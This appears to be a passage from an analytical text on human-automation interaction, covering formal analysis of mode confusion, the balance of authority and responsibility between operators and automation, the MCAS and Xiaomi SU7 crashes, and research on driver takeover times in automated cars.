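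They applied the definition to Rolland, a power wheelchair with a joystick, a ring of sonar sensors and a laser range finder. Its software brakes for obstacles or steers around them, and then returns the chair to its original heading. They found the first problem while writing down what the user can see. In a curve, the back of the chair swings out and may approach an obstacle behind the user's head, and the chair then changes course for no reason the user can see.

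The model checker found two more problems that were new to Bredereke and Lankenau. One was that users feel the joystick at once but the acceleration only a moment later, so they can give a second command before noticing the effect of the first. Bredereke and Lankenau admit that this hardly matters at 6 km/h, and few people would call it a false belief about the mode. The other, more serious problem was that the user believed the steering always returned to straight ahead when the chair stopped, but it can turn while the chair stands still. Someone who does not know this may start moving before turning the wheels far enough, and then fail to clear an obstacle.

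This user was Lankenau himself. He had driven the chair often, had seen its source code and could write his beliefs about it directly in the formal language. One of the repairs corrected his knowledge of the chair. After the repairs, the program searched about 100,000 states and found no further confusion. This proof covers only one expert user, and it holds only while his beliefs about the chair stay the same.

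### Design features that invite confusion

Another approach needs no model of the operator. Leveson and her colleagues listed six kinds of design feature that had caused mode confusion, so that engineers could look for them in a specification. The table gives an example of each.

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The A320 knob that sets an angle in one mode and a rate in another |
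| Inconsistent behaviour | An Airbus A330 that lacked pitch protection in one mode but had it in all the others |
| Indirect mode change | The switch to open descent before the Bangalore crash |
| Limit on the operator's authority | A wheelchair that brakes while its user pushes the joystick forward |
| Unintended side effect | An adjustment of vertical speed that cancels an altitude capture |
| Lack of feedback | A dashboard that does not show that the cruise control is still on |

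In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues cite the 1994 crash of an A330 on a test flight at Toulouse as an example of the sort of inconsistency that a fuller model should expose. They tried to express some of the categories mathematically, using a simplified flight guidance system for a business jet. They defined an indirect mode change as one that happens without any input from the crew, then used a theorem prover to try to prove that none could occur. The proof failed, as they intended, and the cases it left unproved were the exceptions. For example, if the aircraft went too fast while the flight director (the display of steering cues) was off, the system turned the flight director on and activated two modes.

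They looked for ignored inputs in the same way, defining them as crew inputs that do not change the mode. This definition is too broad, because it includes turning a wheel to change the rate of climb within the same mode, which no pilot would consider an ignored input. Searching for indirect mode changes also picks up many useful ones, such as levelling off at the altitude the pilot chose. A list of suspicious features shows designers where to look, but they need some idea of what the operator expects to decide which features could confuse the operator.

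### A worked example from a car

One rule in Ford's BlueCruise 1.0 is simple enough to analyse by hand. According to the NTSB, the hands-free mode has a speed limit of 80 mph. If the driver uses the accelerator to exceed that limit, the car switches to hands-required mode and the icon on the instrument panel changes. The car then checks for torque on the steering wheel and shows a first visual warning after 15 seconds without any. This is an indirect mode change because it is a side effect of the driver's request for more speed.

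The relevant part of the car's behaviour fits in a small table.

| Car's mode | Driver accelerates past 80 mph | 15 seconds without torque |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-free | Switches to hands-required | No warning |
| Hands-required | Stays in hands-required | Visual warning |

Now suppose that a driver knows both modes but has never heard of the speed rule.

| Mode the driver believes is on | Driver accelerates past 80 mph | 15 seconds without torque |
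|---|---|---|
| Hands-free | Stays in hands-free | No warning |
| Hands-required | Stays in hands-required | Visual warning |

Both models start in hands-free mode. The driver accelerates past 80 mph to overtake a lorry and does not look at the icon. The car is now in hands-required mode while the driver believes it is in hands-free mode, so a single event has led to an error state in Heymann and Degani's sense.

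The driver may not find out at once. The camera monitors her gaze in both modes, so there is no reason for an alert if she keeps her eyes on the road. If the 15 seconds start at the moment of the switch, a car travelling at 80 mph (35.8 metres a second) covers about 536 metres before the first warning. During that time she holds a false belief, but nothing has surprised her yet.

One repair is to teach her the rule. The top middle cell of her table then reads "switches to hands-required", and a new search finds no disagreement. This works only if she notices that she has passed 80, which is easy to miss while overtaking. The other repair is to sound a chime when the mode changes and teach drivers that it means "hands on the wheel". Her model then needs no speed rule, because the chime moves it to the right mode. Bredereke and Lankenau recommend making the machine's internal choices observable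 in this way. Her belief is still wrong until she hears the chime, but that should take much less than 15 seconds.

Alternatively, stopping the car from exceeding 80 mph in hands-free mode would remove the error state but create an augmenting state, because a driver who pressed the pedal to pass the lorry would expect the car to accelerate when it could not.

This example illustrates the method and does not explain any crash. In both fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated, the cars were in hands-free mode and travelling below 80 mph.

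### What the search cannot find

A check that finds no violation covers only what the analyst put into the models. Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, combined models of a driver, a car with adaptive cruise control and the road, and checked whether the car would always keep a safe distance. They did not validate the driver model, and say that it can serve as a record of their assumptions about the driver. Their program also searches only a fixed number of steps. If it finds a violation, the modelled system is unsafe, but if it finds none, a violation could still occur after those steps.

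An accurate guess about the operator's mental model matters less for finding faults than for ruling them out. Rushby was looking for error-prone designs, so he needed only a belief that a reasonable pilot might hold. Bredereke and Lankenau quote his argument that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model fits it. If that is right, even a rough guess will reveal many of the worst designs, but it won't show that a design is safe for a pilot who holds a different mistaken belief.

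The search also can't show how common a misunderstanding is. The BlueCruise tables would look the same whether one driver in two or one in a thousand was unaware of the speed rule. Finding out takes a survey or an experiment. Shaikh and Krishnan cite a finding that up to a third of drivers had at some point forgotten whether adaptive cruise control was on. An analyst could use results like this one, or those of the questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues, to decide which false models are worth checking.

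There is little evidence that the predictions match what people do. Rushby's program reproduced an event that had already happened to a crew in a simulator, which shows that the method can find a real trap, but he knew the answer in advance. A stronger test would be to publish the predicted traps, then watch operators who had never seen the analysis. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with a simulation that includes the passage of time. This can help show whether a predicted surprise is physically realistic, but it still relies on a model of the pilot. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) uses analysts to look for ways that a wrong mental model could lead to a harmful action. This approach can include training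 and organisations as well as software, but it relies on the analysts' judgement, whereas a model checker would try every case.

Rushby suggests using the instruction manual as the operator's model, which removes some of the guesswork about what operators think. Comparing the BlueCruise owner's manual with the car, for example, would reveal an omission. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving. According to the NTSB, the manual gives general warnings about the system's limits but does not state this rule.

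Below 65 mph the car may slow down, depending on whether its sensor data identify the object as a hazard with enough certainty. A driver cannot predict from a short table which stationary vehicles will meet that threshold. Controllers that learn their behaviour from data make this problem worse, because a neural network that steers a car need not contain any list of modes. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition could still apply to such a network, since it defines a mode by what the machine may do next rather than by its internal workings. However, the search needs a finite list of states. Engineers could build an approximate list by recording how the network responds to many inputs, but if the search then found no mode confusion, that result would apply only to the list, because the network might respond differently to an untested input.

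A driver who believes only that such a system may or may not brake is never wrong about its braking. Under the formal definition she is therefore never confused about it, but she has to watch the road all the time.

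## Authority, ability and responsibility

A driver can know exactly what her car is doing and watch the road constantly, yet still be unable to prevent a crash because she has too little time or the car does not let her act. Engineers on HAVEit, a European project that built prototypes of highly automated cars and trucks, used four terms that help describe such cases.

Control means influencing a situation so that it develops the way the controller wants. This normally requires perceiving the situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. Ability is having the skill and resources, including time, to do all three. Authority is what the controller is allowed to do, whether or not it is able to do it. Responsibility is a duty assigned in advance, for which the controller must answer to others afterwards.

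Change authority is the authority to decide who performs a task, and it is separate from authority over the task itself. In a HAVEit car, the driver could normally switch between the available levels of automation. The car could usually only suggest a switch, but in an emergency it could also switch by itself.

The engineers argue that the four should match, and in particular that

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

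The symbols compare portions of a task, not measured quantities. Nobody should be held responsible for more of the task than they are allowed to control, because that is unfair, or have authority over more of it than they can handle, because that is unsafe.

### When the four do not match

A robot might carry medicine around a hospital while a porter in another room supervises it and can steer or stop it by remote control.

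Suppose the porter is responsible for any collision but sees the corridor through a camera with a three-second delay. By the time she sees a patient step out, the robot has already hit him. She had the authority to stop the robot at any time, but not the ability to prevent this collision. Training her to react faster would hardly help.

Now suppose the camera works, but only the manufacturer's staff may stop the robot. The porter sees the patient in time and knows what to do, but she isn't allowed to do it. If the hospital still blames her, she has responsibility without authority.

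A machine can have ability without authority. While the porter is steering, the robot detects a patient ahead and could brake in time, but its designers allow it only to sound a buzzer. The porter is looking at her phone, so the robot hits the patient. The opposite mistake is to give a machine authority without ability, for example by letting the robot drive itself through the main entrance when its sensors cannot detect the glass doors. The robot could then hit a door while doing only what it is allowed to do.

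The hardest mismatch to spot comes after the robot has driven itself without trouble for months. The porter still has the authority to stop it and a good view of the corridor, so she seems able to do her job. But she now only watches, and people are bad at passive monitoring. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result.

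### Trading and sharing control

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes between trading, where a person and a machine take turns performing a function, and sharing, where both work on it at the same time. The driving researcher de Winter traces this distinction to a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank.

Inagaki divides sharing into three kinds. The machine can extend what the driver can do, as power steering does. It can relieve the driver of some of the work, as a motor that helps to keep the car in its lane does. It can also take over part of the task, as cruise control does by controlling the speed while the driver steers. Sharing requires a way to combine two commands, whereas trading requires somebody or something to decide when control should pass. The dispute about final authority is mostly about who makes that decision.

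### The argument for final human authority

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, gives a classic argument for leaving the decision to a person. It concerns airliners and goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight.
2. The pilot must therefore be in command.
3. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, either by flying or by managing whoever or whatever is flying.
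4. To be involved, the pilot must have information about the flight.
5. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail.
6. The automation must therefore be predictable, since a pilot can recognise abnormal behaviour only by knowing what is normal.

Billings adds that the automation should monitor the pilot, because people fail too, and that each should have information about what the other is trying to do.

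The law supports the first premise. Under Part 91.3 of the American aviation rules, the pilot in command is legally responsible for the outcome of a flight however much automation is in use, as Amy Pritchett points out in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*. The step from the first premise to the second relies on the first half of the matching rule, the unstated principle that nobody should answer for what they are not allowed to control.

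But lawmakers could assign the responsibility differently, so the argument also needs a reason to give it to a person. Billings's reason is that people can cope with failures that no designer foresaw. He cites the engine failure of a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989 to show how unpredictably aircraft can fail. He thought computers could respond well to new situations only in narrow, well-understood domains. That was a judgement about the computers of 1991, so this part of the argument is the most likely to weaken as machines improve.

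The second half of the matching rule causes more trouble. If a pilot needs two seconds to avoid a collision and has only one, she lacks the ability to avoid it, so under the rule she should not be responsible for avoiding it or have sole authority to do so. Billings accepts part of this, writing that designers must use automation for tasks so time-critical that people may be unable to perform them effectively.

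"Final authority" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the machine does nothing without a person's approval, or only that a person can always overrule the machine. The HAVEit engineers chose the second meaning, so their car could brake in an emergency without permission, but the driver could take back control. Because the law required that a driver could always override the car, the engineers accepted that authority would rest with someone who might be too slow or drowsy to use it.

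Inagaki examined whether the pilot or the computer should decide whether to continue a take-off when an engine seems to fail. The rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and otherwise to continue. Even a short delay matters, because the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and start to slow down. Inagaki calculated the expected loss from each way of assigning the decision, allowing for false alerts and hesitant pilots. By this calculation, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, but the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

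A less drastic remedy would be for the display to show "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", so that the pilot does not have to interpret the warning. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when the pilot and the computer traded authority.

Inagaki also considers the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots responded at once to a ground proximity warning but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier. He argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. It is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together, so the mechanism would have acted without a command but in line with the pilots' intent.

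### When should a machine act unasked?

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, work out the probabilities for two driving situations and ask whether the computer should act or only warn the driver. In one, the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. In the other, the driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car.

For the braking case, U means that the situation is unsafe, S that it is safe, and NA that the driver is taking no action. Quotation marks show what the computer has concluded, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it classifies an unsafe situation correctly. P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver initiates an action after a warning. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, then

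P(warning prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

P(automatic braking prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

P(false intervention) = P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA).

The last formula is the same for a warning and for automatic braking. The first formula has an extra factor for a warning, which cannot be greater than 1, so automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning. From such results, Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machines must sometimes take control without being asked. But the formulas alone do not establish this, because a needless emergency stop on an open road is worse than a needless buzzer. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that another vehicle may hit the car from behind, but they do not weigh the two kinds of error by their seriousness.

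An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the harm each kind of error does. Suppose a computer checks 100,000 moments when the driver is not braking, and 100 of them are real emergencies. Let P("U"|U) be 0.95, P("NA"|NA) 0.99, P(IA|warning) 0.7 and P("U"|S) 0.001. Assume that every emergency ends in a collision unless the system prevents it, that false warnings do no harm, and that one false braking in 20 causes an equally bad collision.

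| | Warning only | Automatic braking | Automatic braking with ten times the false detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 66 | 94 | 94 |
| Collisions not prevented | 34 | 6 | 6 |
| False interventions | 99 | 99 | 989 |
| Collisions caused by false braking | 0 | 5 | 49 |
| Total collisions | 34 | 11 | 55 |

Automatic braking is clearly preferable with the better sensor, but with the worse one it causes more collisions than a warning-only system that uses the better sensor. Safe moments outnumber emergencies by about a thousand to one, so even an error rate of one in a thousand makes false interventions about as common as correct ones.

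A warning system with the worse sensor would also have more than 34 collisions, because its drivers would hear more than ten false warnings for every correct one and many would stop responding. If drivers kept responding as before, the two systems would have the same number of collisions at about 5.7 false detections per 1,000 safe moments.

*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) builds similar trade-offs into a car that predicts conditions a few seconds ahead. The car gives a standard warning when the probability of leaving its operational design domain passes one threshold, and a critical warning when it passes a higher one. If the driver ignores warnings about his fitness to drive and conditions become too dangerous, the car goes into an emergency mode. The paper calls a probability of one half a natural threshold for judging the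 driver fit, although it allows for a stricter one. One half makes sense only if wrongly trusting a drowsy driver is as bad as wrongly doubting an alert one.

The lane-change case adds a choice between two ways of intervening. Under "hard protection", the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. Under "soft protection", the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it with more force. Hard protection prevents at least as many accidents, but soft protection does less harm when the computer is wrong. The computer is also more likely to be wrong here than in the braking case, because it has to infer what the driver intends, for example from glances at the mirror.

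In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan cite, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection. The simulated computer made no mistakes, so false alarms cannot explain their reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resent one that stops them from doing what they want. *Theoretical framework designing human centered automotive automation systems* argues that how control is handed over matters even when the machine has final authority.

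### Ground-collision avoidance and MCAS

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to Inagaki, the system first warns the pilot to pull up, and does not intervene if the pilot does so aggressively. If the pilot does not respond, perhaps because a hard turn has made him black out, the computer flies the aircraft clear and then returns control to him. Inagaki places the system at level 6 on a ten-level scale of automation, where the person has a limited time to veto an action before the machine carries it out. He considers this the first level that violates the principle of final human authority. His account relies on a 1999 description of how designers meant the system to work, so it is not evidence of how many pilots the system has saved.

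The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing designed it to make the aircraft handle like an earlier 737, not as a last resort against a crash. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, examines its part in two fatal crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019.

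On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the airflow gave false readings. The captain's control column, which shakes to warn of a stall, began shaking at takeoff and kept shaking. The crew unknowingly armed MCAS when they retracted the flaps. MCAS then began to push the nose down, using data from the same faulty sensor.

Pulling back on the column would have stopped the stabiliser if the autopilot had been lowering the nose. Boeing disabled this cut-out while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. The pilots could not tell which mode they were in, so they could not tell whether pulling back would stop the stabiliser.

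The captain used switches on the column to undo each movement of the stabiliser. After 21 of these movements, he handed control to the first officer without mentioning what he had been doing. The first officer did not correct the movements enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Earlier, the captain had ordered the flaps extended again. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed extended.

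Both systems act without the pilot's approval, so that alone cannot explain what went wrong with MCAS. The ground-collision system intervenes when the pilot has not responded and there is almost no time left, and it does not intervene if he is already pulling up. MCAS continued to act while the captain pulled back. He could undo each movement, but this did not stop MCAS from activating again, so he had to keep correcting it. A single probability of false intervention also understates this danger, because a broken sensor can produce the same error repeatedly.

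Knowledge also mattered, though it does not account for both crashes. The Lion Air crew had the authority to disable the electric trim, but ability includes recognising the right action, and they had little chance of that because they did not know MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew supposedly did know about MCAS and had refreshed their training in the procedure for disabling it. Telling pilots about such a system is therefore not enough if they must diagnose it amid false stall warnings and conflicting instruments. Barshi and colleagues argue that fear and stress reduced the Lion Air pilots' ability to reason. This is plausible, but they infer it largely from what the pilots said and did, whereas the disabled cut-out was part of the aircraft's design.

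MCAS did not meet several of Billings's conditions, since the Lion Air pilots had no information about it and could not predict what it would do. The ground-collision system is a problem only for the stricter reading of final authority, under which a machine must wait for approval, because a pilot who has blacked out cannot give it.

### Who gets the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The porter with the delayed camera is a clear example, because she is the obvious person to blame but could not have prevented the collision.

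Some operators do have control and neglect it. The San Antonio driver who rarely looked at the road could have watched it, so calling him a crumple zone would excuse too much. The prosecution of the operator in Uber's 2018 crash is harder to judge. Knowing they will have to answer for the result may make people pay more attention, which could help a porter with a good camera, but the threat of punishment does not shorten a three-second delay.

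The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that some machines create a "responsibility gap", in which there may be nobody to blame for what the machine does. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know and control it well enough. A machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its operator could predict. It would then be unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine would make no sense. Elish describes who tends to be blamed and Matthias who could fairly be blamed, so both may be right about the same accident.

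Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible for harm that nobody foresaw. An obvious reply to Matthias is that a company can foresee that a learning machine will do something unexpected, even if it cannot foresee what, and accepts that risk by selling the machine. Rules drawn up by Keith Miller and other scholars make the people who design, develop and deploy such a machine share the responsibility. This works better for risks that the company could have reduced by testing than for an accident that no reasonable test would have revealed. The law can still make the company pay for such an accident, but that does not establish that anyone was morally at fault.

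Matthias's responsibility gap does not apply to MCAS, because MCAS did not learn and its designers could have predicted how it would respond to a false reading, even though the pilots could not.

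## Takeover requests and the time they allow

The driver of a Level 3 car has the authority to take over, and a duty to do so when the car issues a takeover request. Her ability to do so depends largely on how much time she gets, which may be only a few seconds.

### What happens during a takeover

A takeover begins when the car detects that it is reaching a limit, such as missing lane markings or a wreck in its lane. It alerts the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration. The driver notices the signal, looks up from her book, works out what is happening on the road and decides what to do. She also puts the book down and moves her hands to the wheel and her foot to the pedals. Then she steers or brakes, and steadies the car.

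The takeover time is how long the driver takes to intervene after the request. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches the limit, such as the point where it would hit a wreck. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that researchers often use a budget of seven seconds. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres a second, a car covers about 233 metres in that time. In a simulator experiment at this speed by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given seven seconds took an average of 2.89 seconds to intervene. By then the car has travelled about 96 metres, which leaves 137 metres to brake or change lanes.

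The average of 2.89 seconds measures only how long drivers take to act. Liang and colleagues measure the time until the first deliberate input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%. Other studies measure the time until the driver's hands touch the wheel. This reveals little about what the driver understands, because drivers return their hands to the wheel about equally fast in simple and complicated situations, perhaps by reflex. Gold and colleagues found that drivers had poor awareness of the situation even with seven seconds to take over. With five seconds, they intervened sooner, after 2.10 seconds, but they braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots.

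Some evidence seems to point the other way. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the wheel than to perceive and process the request. But understanding a request to take over is much easier than understanding the traffic around the car.

Drivers take longer to steady the car than to take back control. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and Lai, 2014) describes a simulator study in which drivers resumed control either at regular intervals or after they had looked away from the road for a certain time. One estimate from research of this kind is that drivers need about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely.

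### The fallback argument

Level 3 depends on the claim that a person can be the fallback. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The car recognises its limit early enough.
2. The person notices the signal.
3. The person regains an understanding of the situation in time.
4. The car keeps control until then.

All four conditions must hold in the same takeover. If each held 99% of the time, independently of the others, about one takeover in 25 would still go wrong. In practice they are not independent, since a late signal leaves less time to understand the situation.

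### Recognising the limit

Takeover experiments provide almost no evidence about whether cars recognise their limits, because the researchers decide when the request comes. Drivers' experience is more useful. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Autopilot, 82% of whom also used FSD Beta, a version of Tesla's driving software that worked beyond highways. Both are Level 2 systems, so the drivers were supposed to watch the road.

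Many drivers switched the automation off because they expected it to fail, for example in bad weather or on an unusual road. Others did so after it steered erratically, moved towards traffic in the next lane or ran a red light. Some switched it off because the car's driving embarrassed them or because their passengers were nervous. The automation also disengaged itself, usually because it detected that the driver was not attentive enough or was breaking a traffic rule, but sometimes for no reason the driver could identify.

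When a driver takes over because the car is steering into the next lane, she has recognised a limit that the car has missed. A driver reading a book in a Level 3 car could not do this. A Level 3 system on a motorway ought to miss fewer limits than FSD Beta did in a city, but the interviews cannot show how many fewer, or how common each problem was. Nordhoff and De Winter found their participants through online communities, many of them for Tesla owners. Of the participants, 91% were men and 30% were engineers.

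A crash in Tongling, China, on 29 March 2025 shows how little a driver can do after a late warning. A Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier where roadworks had closed its lane, and all three people on board died. CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025), Carscoops and Pandayoo reported the log that Xiaomi published.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
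| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead, and the car begins to brake |
| 22:44:25 | Driver in control, steering left, with the brake at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Brake at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Impact |

The driver had between two and four seconds from the warning to the impact. Even at a constant 116 km/h, the car would have covered less than 130 metres in four seconds. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports an impact at 97 km/h, three seconds after the driver took over, which is the upper end of the range in the log.

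According to the log, the driver took over about a second after the warning, faster than the average in most experiments. If the log is right, the handover was late because the warning was late. Taking over within a second does not mean that the driver understood the situation, and he or she may have seen the barrier before the warning.

However, this was a driver-assistance feature, so the driver had to watch the road and should not have relied on a warning. The two earlier alerts suggest inattention, but the second came more than seven minutes before the obstacle warning, so they do not show where the driver was looking at 22:44. All these times come from the manufacturer, and Fortune (2025) reported that the police were still investigating. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, says that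 Chinese regulators were finalising stricter rules for driver assistance by July 2025.

### Noticing the signal

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Their comparisons of conditions within the same experiment are the best evidence on what speeds up or slows a response, because everything else stayed the same.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
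| Sound instead of a visual signal only | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Vibration instead of a visual signal only | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed instead of staying alert | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Handheld device instead of none | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds longer |

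The figures for sound, vibration and closed eyes each come from five or fewer studies, but they fit common sense, since someone looking at a phone can easily miss a light on the dashboard.

These averages don't show how many people would never respond. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot be used to determine how likely a crash is or what time budget is safe. An experiment with alert volunteers who know that a request is coming will include few such cases.

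A driver can also hear a request and decide not to act on it. Liang and colleagues cite a concern that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, because the road ahead still looks clear. Actual false alarms would presumably make this mistake more likely.

### Understanding the situation in time

The average takeover time across the 520 experimental conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected was 2.72 seconds. The averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers must have varied even more. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a one-minute countdown. In another experiment, drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds.

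Drivers take longer to respond to a takeover request when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver who has a minute may check the mirrors and adjust her seat before taking over. This makes takeover times hard to interpret, because a slow response may mean that a driver was struggling or that she was being sensible, and a fast one may be a panicked swerve.

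Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a simulated automated car, either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, and take over without time pressure when it prompted them. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who were reading responded more slowly and varied more. Stanton argues that designers should accommodate this whole range instead of the average. This makes sense for a planned motorway exit, where allowing more time has little downside, but the results do not show that anyone would need 25 seconds in an emergency.

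Some drivers can run out of time even when the average takeover time is well within the limit, because most takeovers are quick but some take much longer. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues include, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common model for data skewed in this way, about 8% took more than seven seconds. The situation was not urgent, so some of these drivers could probably have taken over faster.

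Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need and add a margin:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

They calculate from earlier studies an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But these numbers depend heavily on which time budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the eleven studies in their table, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so a longer one might have worked better. The recommendation also depends on the criterion used. In one study, where the aim was takeovers that were both safe and efficient, ten seconds was acceptable, while older people in another preferred 45 seconds to 15.

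Predicting what a particular driver needs is also hard. In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024) tried to predict drivers' awareness from eye movements, heart rate and other data, using the 44 of 67 participants whose data were usable. The model's typical error was large, at 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 3. It also predicted drivers' ratings of their own awareness, so its target didn't account for things drivers had missed without knowing it.

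Even a perfect prediction of how long the driver needs to take over would not help with a hazard that the car detects late. If the driver needs eight seconds and the car will reach a barrier in three, the car has to respond without the driver.

### From the simulator to the road

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. In 92 of the 129, the same people took part in more than one condition, and people respond about a second faster after a single takeover. An owner whose car has not requested a takeover for six months may respond more like a first-time participant.

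*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 in a Tesla Model S on British motorways. Both groups could take over when they felt it was safe.

| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest takeover time | 1.97 seconds | 1.21 seconds |
| Median | 4.56 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Longest | 25.75 seconds | 15.41 seconds |

The drivers on the road were faster, but unlike those in the simulator, they had extra driver training, a safety driver beside them, and instructions from the researchers to keep track of what the Autopilot was doing. They could also switch it off by braking, whereas the simulator drivers had to press a button on a central screen.

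Eriksson and colleagues also report strong correlations between the two sets of times and conclude that simulators are good at showing relative differences. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they sorted each set from shortest to longest before correlating them. Two rising lists will correlate strongly whether or not similar drivers behaved alike. The result shows that the two distributions have similar shapes.

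Manufacturers' records from real cars show even shorter times. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers at four companies. These short times may be due more to who was driving than to the real roads. Google reported a similar figure, 0.84 seconds, for professional test drivers, whose job was to watch. These figures are not a good guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

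### If nobody responds

A slow response matters less if the car keeps driving and starts to brake than if it gives up control when it issues the request, because the driver has more time. Mok and colleagues (2015) switched off the automation in a simulator 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a hazard, without warning. Few of the drivers with two seconds got past it safely. A car's software can also delay braking without alerting anyone, as it did in Uber's test vehicle in 2018.

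UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It has been in force since January 2021, and an amendment adopted in 2022 raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. In practice, few models go that fast. Dong and colleagues report that only a handful of private Level 3 cars were legal when they wrote, with restrictions such as a 95 km/h limit.

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The car must continue to drive after issuing one. If the driver does not respond, the car must start a minimum risk manoeuvre. It normally waits at least ten seconds after the demand began, although a severe failure can justify starting at once. During the manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, usually at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes over. If a collision is imminent, the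 car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

For a planned event such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared, so the demand must come at least 524 metres before the event. This distance is easy to allow when the event is on a map. For an unplanned event, the demand comes when the car detects the problem, which may be much later.

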